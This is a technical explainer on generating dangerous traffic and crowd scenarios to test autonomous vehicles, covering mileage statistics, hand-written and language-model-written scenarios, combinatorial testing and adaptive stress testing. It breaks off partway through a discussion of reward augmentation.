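# Generating Dangerous Traffic and Crowd Scenarios to Train and Test Autonomous Vehicles and Social Robots

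## Why are dangerous scenarios made artificially?

Serious accidents are too rare to learn much from, and nobody can stage them with live pedestrians. Developers of driverless cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people therefore do much of their testing and training in artificial situations. They generate traffic and crowds in which something goes wrong, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway or a child running into the road after a ball. Engineers write some of these events by hand, find others by automatic search, and generate others with models trained on recordings of real streets. Researchers usually call this work safety-critical scenario generation.

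### A pedestrian behind a van

A self-driving car is travelling down a residential street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Fifteen metres ahead, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, sees the car and freezes. Engineers can build this moment in a simulator, a program that computes how the street and everyone on it change from one instant to the next. The driving software is the system under test, and the car it drives is the vehicle under test. The pedestrian and the driver of a car behind are background agents. The whole sequence of events is a scenario, which *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines by the fixed surroundings, the starting state of everything that moves, and what each moving thing then does.

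Engineers also divide the driving software into three modules. Perception detects what is around the car, such as a person half hidden by a van. The planner decides how the car should move next, for example whether to brake or swerve, and control operates the brakes and steering to carry out that decision. Testing perception requires images or laser scans of the scene, but testing the planner requires only the positions and movements of the people and cars.

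Time-to-collision measures how tight the encounter is. It is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

time-to-collision = gap between them / speed at which the gap is closing

Ding and colleagues give the time-to-collision formula for one car following another, which is defined only while the car behind is faster. The frozen pedestrian is not moving along the road, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, and the time-to-collision is 15 / 10 = 1.5 seconds.

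Whether the car can do anything with that second and a half is a separate matter. Suppose it starts braking half a second after the pedestrian appears, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, a hard stop on dry asphalt. It covers 5 metres before the brakes bite and about 7 more while they work, and it stops some 3 metres short. A crash here would be an avoidable collision, one that some physically possible action of the system under test would have prevented. Put the pedestrian 6 metres away and no braking is quick enough, because braking alone takes 7 metres. (A careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the van, so even this crash is open to argument.)

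Engineers can take a recording of a real street on which nobody stepped out, add a pedestrian who does, and have the other cars repeat their recorded movements, a method called log replay. When the software brakes for the pedestrian, the car behind hits it, because that car had no reason to slow down in the recording. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, compares this to stepping into a video. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so the car behind also brakes, whether in time or too late. In an open-loop test, engineers only compare the software's output with a recording.

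Waymo's post also applies "open-loop" to log replay, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for software that produces one fixed path with no feedback from its surroundings. The paper also reports that popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replay, so they often react crudely or not at all.

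### Counting miles

The obvious alternative to creating dangerous scenarios artificially is to drive on real roads and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety this way.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n, which for a small F is very nearly e^(−Fn). Suppose a fleet has a clean record over n miles, and its developers want to claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is no worse than F. They need n to be so large that a fleet with rate F would have stayed clean only 5% of the time:

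e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = −ln 0.05 / F, or about 3 / F

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

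Kalra and Paddock also put harder questions, and did the same sums for injuries and for crashes of any kind.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', from a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
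| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so road driving can show how driverless cars compare with human drivers on injuries, and large differences show up sooner than small ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own safety data hub reports 82% fewer over a longer record. Comparing deaths this way takes much longer, and the evidence arrives after the cars are already carrying passengers.

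Ten years on, Waymo's reported total has passed 275 million miles. The company reported more than 200 million driverless miles in an August 2026 post, and its data hub now lists 271.3 million through June, in five metropolitan areas. Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, as the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (2026) reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*. No other American fleet in these sources has driven nearly as many miles. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure may include miles with a human supervisor. Even if nobody died, 10 million miles would only rule out a rate above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 25 times the human rate.

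Still, Waymo has not met the 2016 standard even though it has passed the required mileage, because the standard also requires a record without deaths. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo did not start the crash, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates.

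A deeper problem is that F applies to one version of the software on one kind of car. Developers keep changing both, and a change can raise or lower F. Miles driven by the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that there is reason to think the two behave alike in the situations that kill people, which is what the miles were supposed to establish. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company's fleet had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it added about 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace, a single unchanged version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. It would not stay unchanged that long; in July Waymo was already trying out its sixth-generation system on a new car.

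Waymo pools the miles driven by many software releases, arguing that researchers did the same with earlier safety technology such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the record by version reduces statistical power. Pooling seems right for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it is less useful to an engineer who must decide this week whether to release a new build.

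A recent case shows that even a repair aimed at a known problem may not fix it. Waymo's taxis had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and the company said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked and stated that most of the reported incidents came after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

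### The curse of rarity

Even if a company drives the miles and keeps every recording, a machine will learn rather little about crashes from the recordings. The events that matter are so improbable that most of the available data contain almost no information about them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gave this problem its name. The paper distinguishes it from the older "curse of dimensionality", which also affects driving and is the explosive growth in the number of possible situations as more things can vary, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of each road user.

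The rarity of dangerous moments causes the mileage problem above in testing, and it hinders learning in a different way. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of driving moments, computes how the parameters should change to do better in each one, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. In Liu and Feng's model, all of the useful direction comes from critical moments. The contributions of ordinary moments average out to zero in the long run, but they add noise to each estimate. If one moment in a million is critical, the noise from the rest hides its contribution.

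Liu and Feng prove that if the pushes are as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, counting every ordinary moment as zero leaves the estimate correct on average and cuts its variance by a factor of at least one over the share of critical moments, here a million. The assumption is strong, and they defend it mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Still, a developer may gain more by discarding data from ordinary moments than by collecting more of the same data.

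In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the eight cars nearest to a simulated driverless car and make that car crash. They rewarded the network only when a crash happened. It failed to learn from the full data, but learned to raise the crash rate after they removed the uncritical moments, which made up 80.5% of episodes and 99.3% of time steps. Although this network was learning to attack, the scarcity of critical moments is also an obstacle for a network learning to drive.

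Deciding which moments are critical is hard. The network needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash as well as crashes, because with crashes alone it would receive only penalties and never learn what works. A crash recording may also consist mostly of ordinary driving, up to the point where somebody does something dangerous.

Liu and Feng find the same curse of rarity in other parts of the driving software. Image recognition research usually deals with imbalances of around a hundred to one, while the imbalance for dangerous driving events is closer to a million to one. If software that predicts people's behaviour overestimates the chance that someone will step out from behind a van, the car drives very slowly down every street with parked vans, and if it underestimates that chance, the car eventually hits someone. When the true chance is one in a million, a very small absolute error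 can cause either outcome. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the argument to robots and medical devices.

### What the danger is for

Dangerous events are rare, so engineers generate scenarios in which they are common. The conclusions engineers can draw from these scenarios depend on which of three easily confused purposes they were generated for.

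One reason to make dangerous scenarios artificially is to find faults. Engineers look for scenarios in which the car hits a pedestrian so that they can work out why. How often these scenarios happen on real streets hardly matters, as long as they could happen and the car could have avoided the crash. Finding no crash proves much less than finding one, since the search covers only what the simulator can represent and may miss unknown hazardous scenarios, which are harmful situations that the developers have not identified.

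*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) starts from the difficulty of defining correct driving. A car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck has broken a rule but may well have done the right thing. The paper proposes measuring safety on a continuous scale, for instance by the smallest time-to-collision in a drive, and defines risk as the probability that this number falls below some threshold in ordinary traffic. A raw count of crashes from a test with many dangerous situations doesn't measure that probability, so engineers have to weight each result according to how much more common they made it, a technique called importance sampling.

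During training, the system repeatedly encounters dangerous scenarios and adapts to them, so the mix of dangerous and ordinary scenarios matters. A car trained on streets where every van hides a pedestrian may learn to drive very slowly. Feng and colleagues generated near misses, along with weights that recover how often they occur in real traffic. They thought these would be useful for training but left that to later work.

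A scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 6 metres ahead of the car is useless for finding faults in the car's braking, because no braking would have helped. A risk estimate still has to include it if people do step out that close. Training on it cannot improve the car's emergency stop, but it might teach the car to pass parked vans more slowly.

Ding and colleagues sort methods of generating such scenarios into three families by their source of information. Data-driven methods use only recordings, which engineers replay, alter at random or feed to a model that learns to generate new traffic. Adversarial methods run the system under test in a simulator and use its behaviour as feedback to adjust the scenario until the system fails. Knowledge-based methods use expert-written rules or other outside knowledge to guide and limit what the generator produces. According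 to their survey, most methods available in 2022 could not make a scenario both realistic and dangerous.

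## How do people write dangerous scenarios by rule?

Engineers who write scenarios by hand use what people already know about crashes to make a list of hazards. They then describe each hazard precisely enough for a simulator to run it and choose which variations to test.

### Sources of hazards

The largest source is police records. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019), written for NHTSA, sorts American crashes involving cars, vans and light pickups into 36 types. Each type describes how the vehicles were moving and the event that made the crash imminent, such as a car drifting off the road or turning across another vehicle's path. The types fall into nine groups, which together cover 94% of the fatal crashes and 89% of all crashes reported to the police. Tests for every type would still leave out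 about 1,500 fatal crashes a year. The counts also help to set priorities, which was one aim of an earlier NHTSA list, *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*.

Traffic law gives scenario writers a vocabulary. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) suggests taking terms from traffic regulations and from the German standard for building motorways. Traffic law also describes what everyone on the road is supposed to do, so a scenario writer can create a hazard from almost any rule by having someone break it.

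Experts can also start from the machine's own faults. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis in which they combine a driving situation with a malfunction and rate the result by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and whether anyone involved could still prevent the harm. Sudden unwanted braking rates low in an empty car park and high on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Menzel and colleagues describe a German project on an unmanned vehicle that protects road works on the hard shoulder. The analysts were able to go through every combination of scenario elements, together with descriptions of possible failures, because the vehicle had such a narrow job.

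### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

A reconstruction of a real crash gives more detail than crash statistics do. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with all 107 fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city where Waymo runs taxis. The researchers, all Waymo employees, obtained usable records for 92 of the crashes and paid an outside engineering firm to work out how everyone had been moving before the impact. The firm did not know who would use the reconstructions or why.

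They then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. They called whoever made the first unexpected move the initiator and the other party the responder. After they dropped motorcyclists, pedestrians, heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and places Waymo's maps did not cover, 72 crashes were left, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

When the researchers replaced the human driver with the software, they shifted its starting point so that it would still meet the other vehicle. Otherwise, if the human had been speeding and the software kept to the limit, the software would reach the junction later and the crash would disappear only because of timing. To calculate the shift, they first worked out where the software would be if the other vehicle were absent. They started the software far enough back that its simulated sensors could not yet detect the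 other vehicle. The other vehicle took no evasive action, even where the real driver had braked. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role given to Waymo's software | Cases | No collision | Less severe collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided the initiators' crashes by doing things like stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap before turning left, so its perfect score there is weak evidence that it reacts quickly. Software that never runs a red light will pass a test that puts it in the place of a driver who crashed by running one, however slow its reactions are.

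The responder cases are harder, because somebody else has already made the mistake. The software avoided 32 of these crashes, 20 of them without braking or steering hard. It only made four others less severe, and in each of those another road user turned left across its path at the last moment. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%, while in another the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph. In the remaining three crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and there was little the car could have done.

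With only 39 cases, the 82% avoided is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 91%. A bigger worry is that most of the reconstructions contain no other traffic, because the police files left it out, so no passing lorry or waiting car could block the software's view. The software avoided all ten crashes in which it had to respond to a pedestrian, but it is hard to know how many of the real drivers had an equally clear view. The study also compared the software only with the people who crashed, rather than with a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human. The software it tested dates from February 2021 and is now several years old.

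Each reconstruction gives one version of one crash. Scanlon and colleagues note that engineers can also use it as a starting point, changing the speeds or positions to see how else the event might have gone. To do that, the engineers have to specify which details may change and by how much.

### From a sentence to a single test

Menzel and colleagues noticed that different stages of development need scenarios described in conflicting ways. Experts who analyse hazards want a sentence they can discuss, while a simulator needs an exact number for everything. They proposed three levels of description, which engineers now use widely. Their example is a car following a truck, but the levels work the same way for a cut-in, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of another.

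| Level | The cut-in at that level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the lane of the vehicle under test, a short distance ahead of it. |
| Logical | Vehicle under test: 20 to 36 m/s. Other car: 15 to 30 m/s, and slower than the vehicle under test. Gap when it starts to move over: 5 to 45 m. Duration of the lane change: 2 to 6 s. |
| Concrete | 30 m/s, 22 m/s, 15 m, 2 s. |

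A logical scenario can also specify how likely each value is and how the values depend on one another. Only a concrete scenario can be run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that a concrete scenario also needs a criterion for passing before it counts as a test.

In the concrete scenario above, the gap closes at 30 − 22 = 8 metres per second, so the cars would touch in just under two seconds. Suppose the vehicle under test starts to brake after half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second. Before it matches the other car's speed, it uses up this much of the gap:

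8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 8.6 metres

In a cut-in test with a gap of 15 metres, the car being tested stays about 6 metres clear, but with a gap of 5 metres, braking cannot prevent a crash. Both tests come from the same sentence and belong to the same logical scenario, so "we tested cut-ins" means very little without the numbers.

### Too many combinations

If a logical scenario has k parameters and engineers pick m values for each, the number of concrete scenarios is m^k. The cut-in's four parameters, with five values each, give 5⁴ = 625 tests. Adding weather, time of day, vehicle type, road curvature, slope and surface grip makes ten parameters and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests. One simulator running one test a minute would need more than 18 years to finish them.

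Combinatorial testing gets round this by giving up on covering every combination. It covers every pair of values instead, or every triple. Take three parameters with two values each, which have eight combinations in all:

| Test | Road | Light | Vehicle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Truck |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Truck |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. Test 4 will detect a failure that happens whenever the road is wet at night, but none of the four tests will detect one that happens only with a truck on a wet road at night.

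The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each contain 45 pairs of parameters and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. A single test covers 45 of these at once, so 25 tests is the theoretical minimum for all pairs. For triples the minimum is 125. Real sets come out somewhat larger. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the American standards institute, covers all triples of ten on-off settings with 13 tests instead of 1,024. It gives the number of tests as roughly proportional to

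m^t × log k

where t is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. Going from 10 parameters to 20 therefore adds only about 30% more tests, while the number of full combinations is squared.

The argument for testing only pairs or triples of values rests on studies of past software failures. NIST found that most failures depend on one or two values, and that none in the programs it examined needed more than six. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of failures, at most two triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%. But the programs studied were ones such as browsers, servers and medical devices. Driving software may not follow the same pattern, because a crash in traffic may well require a particular speed, gap, road surface and blocked view at the same time.

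Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because tests at a few fixed values can miss failures that occur between them. In the cut-in, if engineers test gaps of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 metres at the speeds above, no braking is quick enough at 5 metres, and braking is easy from 15 metres up. A faulty planner that takes 0.7 seconds to react instead of 0.5 needs 10.2 metres. It would crash at a gap of 9 or 10 metres, where a healthy planner would narrowly avoid a collision, but the five tests could not tell the two apart. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems Test Scenario Generation Methods* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to choose only intervals this way and then draw exact values from inside them. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) offers another,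 which is to use combinations for the discrete choices and an automatic search for the continuous ones.

*ComOpT* (2021) lets engineers write rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as a straight road and a left turn at a junction. It then picks each new test to cover as many untested combinations as possible. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. But this way of choosing tests doesn't use the results of earlier ones, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) classes it as naive search, inefficient when dangerous combinations are rare.

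### Scenario languages

Writing even a few hundred concrete scenarios by hand is tedious, so engineers use special languages for them. In the programming language Scenic, one short program can describe a range of scenarios. The cut-in might be written as shown below in a simplified notation close to Scenic's, where "ego" is the usual name for the vehicle under test and the text after each # is a comment.

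```
egoSpeed = Range(20, 36)      # metres per second, drawn anew for each run
carSpeed = Range(15, 30)
gap      = Range(5, 45)       # metres
require carSpeed < egoSpeed   # otherwise throw the draw away and try again

behavior CutIn:
    keep lane at carSpeed until distance to ego < gap
    change into the lane of ego

ego   = Car at egoSpeed, driven by the software under test
other = Car in the next lane, 60 metres ahead of ego, with behavior CutIn
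```

The program is a logical scenario, and each run produces a concrete scenario with specific values. An engineer who saves the values from a run that ended in a crash can rerun the same event after a repair.

OpenSCENARIO, a file format from the standards association ASAM, describes a scenario more like a stage script. *BridgeGen* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists its main parts as a storyboard that contains the events, actions that place each road user and set its speed, and triggers that determine when an event begins. For the cut-in, one action would place the other car and another would set its speed to 22 m/s. A trigger would then start a lane-change action when the gap fell to 15 metres. A separate file in the OpenDRIVE format describes the road.

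BridgeGen writes both files automatically from a list of parameter values. It also applies rules, which people must still devise, about which values go together. These rules are needed because the simulator CARLA lets users set heavy rain under a clear sky.

### Language models as scenario writers

A large language model can write this kind of code from an ordinary sentence. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use generative AI to test driving software. In one of the systems, Text2Scenario, the model picks the weather, the road and the road users from a fixed dictionary, and a program then assembles an OpenSCENARIO file from ready-made pieces. In another system, the model writes Scenic code directly. If the code fails to run, the system sends the description, the code and the error message back to the model for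 correction. The user can also watch the simulation and ask for changes.

Scenario code may run without errors and still show the wrong event. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models turn the same descriptions into scenarios, then scored the results on criteria including faithfulness to the description and whether the code would run. The models averaged 80, 74 and 63, and their scores differed most on turning manoeuvres. The test had only six scenes, and newer models would probably do better, but a team still has to check that a scenario contains a particular hazard before saying it has tested it.

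The systems above mostly rely on a user to describe the danger. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, introduces ScenGE. This system starts from a harmless scene, such as a car driving through a junction, and uses the model to identify what could go wrong.

First, a program searches a small library for passages relevant to the scene. The library holds 27 driving regulations from the United States, Germany and China, 100 questions and answers from driving-licence tests, and 14 crash types from NHTSA's typology. The model uses the regulations and licence questions as examples of proper driving, so that it can have a road user break the rules, and it uses the crash types as patterns to copy. It then specifies one threatening road user's type, position and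 behaviour, along with the kind of road and the state of the traffic light. For example, it might describe a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked truck.

Next, the system puts these details into a ready-made Scenic template and runs the program in CARLA.

In the last stage, it adds ten ordinary cars and records how they move. It calculates which four are most relevant to the vehicle under test and the threat, and at which moment, then adjusts the part of each car's path around that moment. Liu and colleagues describe the adjustment as drawing the car closer to the vehicle under test and towards the line between that vehicle and the threat, while a penalty on abrupt changes keeps the motion smooth. One car may block the lane into which the vehicle under test could have swerved, and another may hide the pedestrian. In the final test, the four cars follow their new paths without deviating,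 so only the vehicle under test can react.

Liu and colleagues used each of six methods to generate 800 scenarios from eight basic situations, such as lane changes and unprotected left turns. They ran the scenarios against three driving programs that had learned by trial and error in simulation. On average, the programs crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios. The reported gain of 32 percentage points is over the five earlier methods' mean of 50.0%. The best of those five, ChatScene, which also uses a language model, had a crash rate of 75.1%, about 7 points below ScenGE's. ChatScene's rate was slightly higher than ScenGE's in two of the eight situations.

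It is unclear which part of ScenGE contributes most to its collision rate. Removing the crash types from the library lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, and removing the licence questions lowered it by 4.6. Moving six cars instead of four made the scenarios less dangerous. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra cars got in one another's way and made the driving program more cautious.

A more basic weakness of the collision rate is that it counts avoidable and unavoidable crashes alike. ScenGE deliberately closes escape routes and blocks views, and in one example illustrated in the paper, the surrounding cars leave the vehicle under test no safe way out. Without a count of avoidable collisions, nobody can say how much of the 82% would help an engineer find faults.

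ScenGE had a smaller effect on LMDrive, a driving program built on a language model. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 on empty routes to 83.7 with the single threat and 80.4 when the surrounding cars were added, but this second drop is smaller than the variation between runs. A 2025 version of the paper also reports trials on a closed road with a real automated car, whose maker it does not name. The car failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from out of view in 11 of 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. Because they covered only two scenarios and included no comparison method, the trials provide little evidence about ScenGE. Thirty licensed drivers found videos of ScenGE's scenarios plausible.

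### Labour and the fixed list

When software fails a scenario written from a known hazard, engineers know what they were testing. They can read the scenario, rerun it with the same parameters after a fix, and trace it to a crash type or a line in the hazard analysis. Methods that only search for collisions can lose these advantages, and may produce a pile-up in which nobody can tell which car was to blame. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a library of crash knowledge to fix the type of collision in advance and allows only one car to cause it, while up to two others hem in the vehicle under test without touching it. The system produced the intended type of conflict in 92.2% of cases and no multiple collisions, but in that experiment the vehicle under test only replayed its recorded path and could not try to escape.

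This clarity takes a lot of work. For Chandler, people had to request records from three public agencies and reconstruct each crash, and they got 72 usable cases from ten years of traffic deaths across the city. Language models greatly reduce the work of writing scenarios, and ScenGE needs only about a minute and a half of GPU time for each one. But people still chose its regulations and 14 crash types, and designed its template, which allows only one main threat.

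More computing does not add parameters to the list either. If nobody included the height of a lorry's trailer, no set of pairs or triples will vary it, and hazards missing from the list stay untested however many scenarios the generator produces. Rules meant to keep scenarios sensible can even remove known hazards. Hao and colleagues give the rule that pedestrians may move only on crosswalks as an example of a realistic constraint. In the Chandler simulations, nine pedestrians walked across the path of a vehicle driven by Waymo's software, all of them either outside a crosswalk or while the oncoming traffic had a green light.

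## How does an automatic search find failures?

An automatic search runs a scenario, measures how close it came to a crash, and uses the result to choose the next scenario. Combinatorial testing lacks this feedback. Adaptive stress testing is a well-documented kind of adversarial search that engineers first used on software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

### The most likely crash

The program controls disturbances, meaning everything in the simulation that would otherwise vary at random. At a crosswalk, these might be how a pedestrian speeds up or turns at each moment, and the error in the car's sensor readings of the pedestrian's position. Once the program has fixed every disturbance, the run can go only one way, so anyone can replay it.

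Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here a is the disturbance at each time step, s is the state of the simulation, and E is the set of states that count as failures, usually collisions. P is the probability of the whole sequence. It comes from a model, supplied by engineers, of how pedestrians usually walk and how large sensor errors usually are. If that model is wrong, the ranking of crashes is wrong too.

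Without P, the search could return very unlikely events, such as a pedestrian who leaps sideways at the speed of a sprinter. Finding the most likely failure also shows that every other failure is at most that probable. This doesn't limit their combined probability, because a thousand other crashes, each half as likely, are together 500 times as likely. Estimating that total is a separate task that requires importance sampling.

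The search is a loop. A program called the solver picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has happened. A reward function turns this into a single number, which the solver uses to choose better disturbances. A collision gets a reward of zero, a run that ends without one gets a huge penalty, and each step gets a penalty that is larger for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if each step's penalty is the log-probability of its disturbance, the run with the best total is the most likely crash.

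Two kinds of solver are common. Tree search builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried after each history of earlier ones. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the rule for choosing the next branch, which is to take the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance, N is how often the search has reached this point, and n is how often it chose this disturbance there. With c = 1 and N = 100, a disturbance tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.3, while one tried twice gets 1.5. The search therefore keeps returning to disturbances it has rarely tried.

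The other solver uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The network takes in the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the centre of a bell curve. The program draws the next disturbance from that curve. After each batch of runs, training makes disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

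Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried both solvers on a deliberately simple case. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph from 35 metres away, with no other traffic. Its software is a modified car-following model, which treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and keeps a safe distance. For each pedestrian, the search sets six numbers at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity, each in two directions. All six are zero on average, so the expected pedestrian walks straight across at a steady pace.

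The reward is

- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without one
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

The distance term gives the solver a hint early on, when it has not yet caused any crash. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the expected one in units of its usual spread. For a single number, it is the deviation divided by the square root of the variance. Acceleration across the street has a variance of 0.1, so if a pedestrian speeds up by 0.2 m/s² and nothing else changes,

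M = 0.2 / √0.1 ≈ 0.63, and the reward is −ln(1.63) ≈ −0.49

Sideways acceleration has a variance of 0.01. The same 0.2 m/s² applied sideways gives M = 2 and a reward of about −1.10, so the solver receives a larger penalty for making pedestrians swerve than for making them speed up.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps, average run | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
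|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 18,500 | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, one from each side | 16.1 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The second scenario exposed a weakness in the car's driving model. The pedestrian starts off the road and walks at 1.4 m/s, reaching the middle of the lane in just under 3 seconds. By then the car, if it holds its starting speed, has covered about 32 of its 35 metres. The reward of −1.7 shows that the network needed almost no disturbance to cause this crash. The car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, so it had little time to respond when the pedestrian stepped out. Koren and colleagues had written the driving model and already knew about the flaw, so the experiment shows only that the search can find a known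 fault. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into its path, and these crashes did not help them work out how to improve the car.

Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. This holds in only two of the three scenarios, and only because they multiplied the tree search average by 100 to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result. The table above shows the average without that multiplication. The two counts still measure different things, because steps are counted until a collision for tree search and until the network settles on a solution for reinforcement learning. The better rewards that reinforcement learning achieved are stronger evidence for it than the step counts.

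Both solvers used −log(1 + M) as a stand-in for log-probability, so they were not strictly searching for the most likely crash. This reward subtracts 1.10 for one step with M = 2 and 1.82 for ten steps with M = 0.2. Under the bell curve that models the pedestrian, log-probability falls by M²/2, which is 2 for the single large disturbance and 0.2 in total for the ten small ones. The reward therefore favors one large disturbance over many small ones, although the small ones are more likely. It also exaggerated tree search's shortcomings, because tree search left small amounts of sensor noise throughout each run. Without that noise, its reward in the first scenario would have been −71, close to the network's −62.

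### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report two faults in adaptive stress testing. It tends to find crashes that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into a stopped car, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. They changed the reward separately for each fault and left combining the two changes to later work.

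To avoid counting unavoidable crashes as failures, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and what a driver must do when a gap becomes unsafe. With their settings, a car travelling at 11 m/s needs about 9 metres to stop for someone who isn't moving along the road. If the gap ahead is the last to become unsafe, the car must brake hard, and if the gap to the side is the last, it must stop drifting towards the pedestrian. A crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run.

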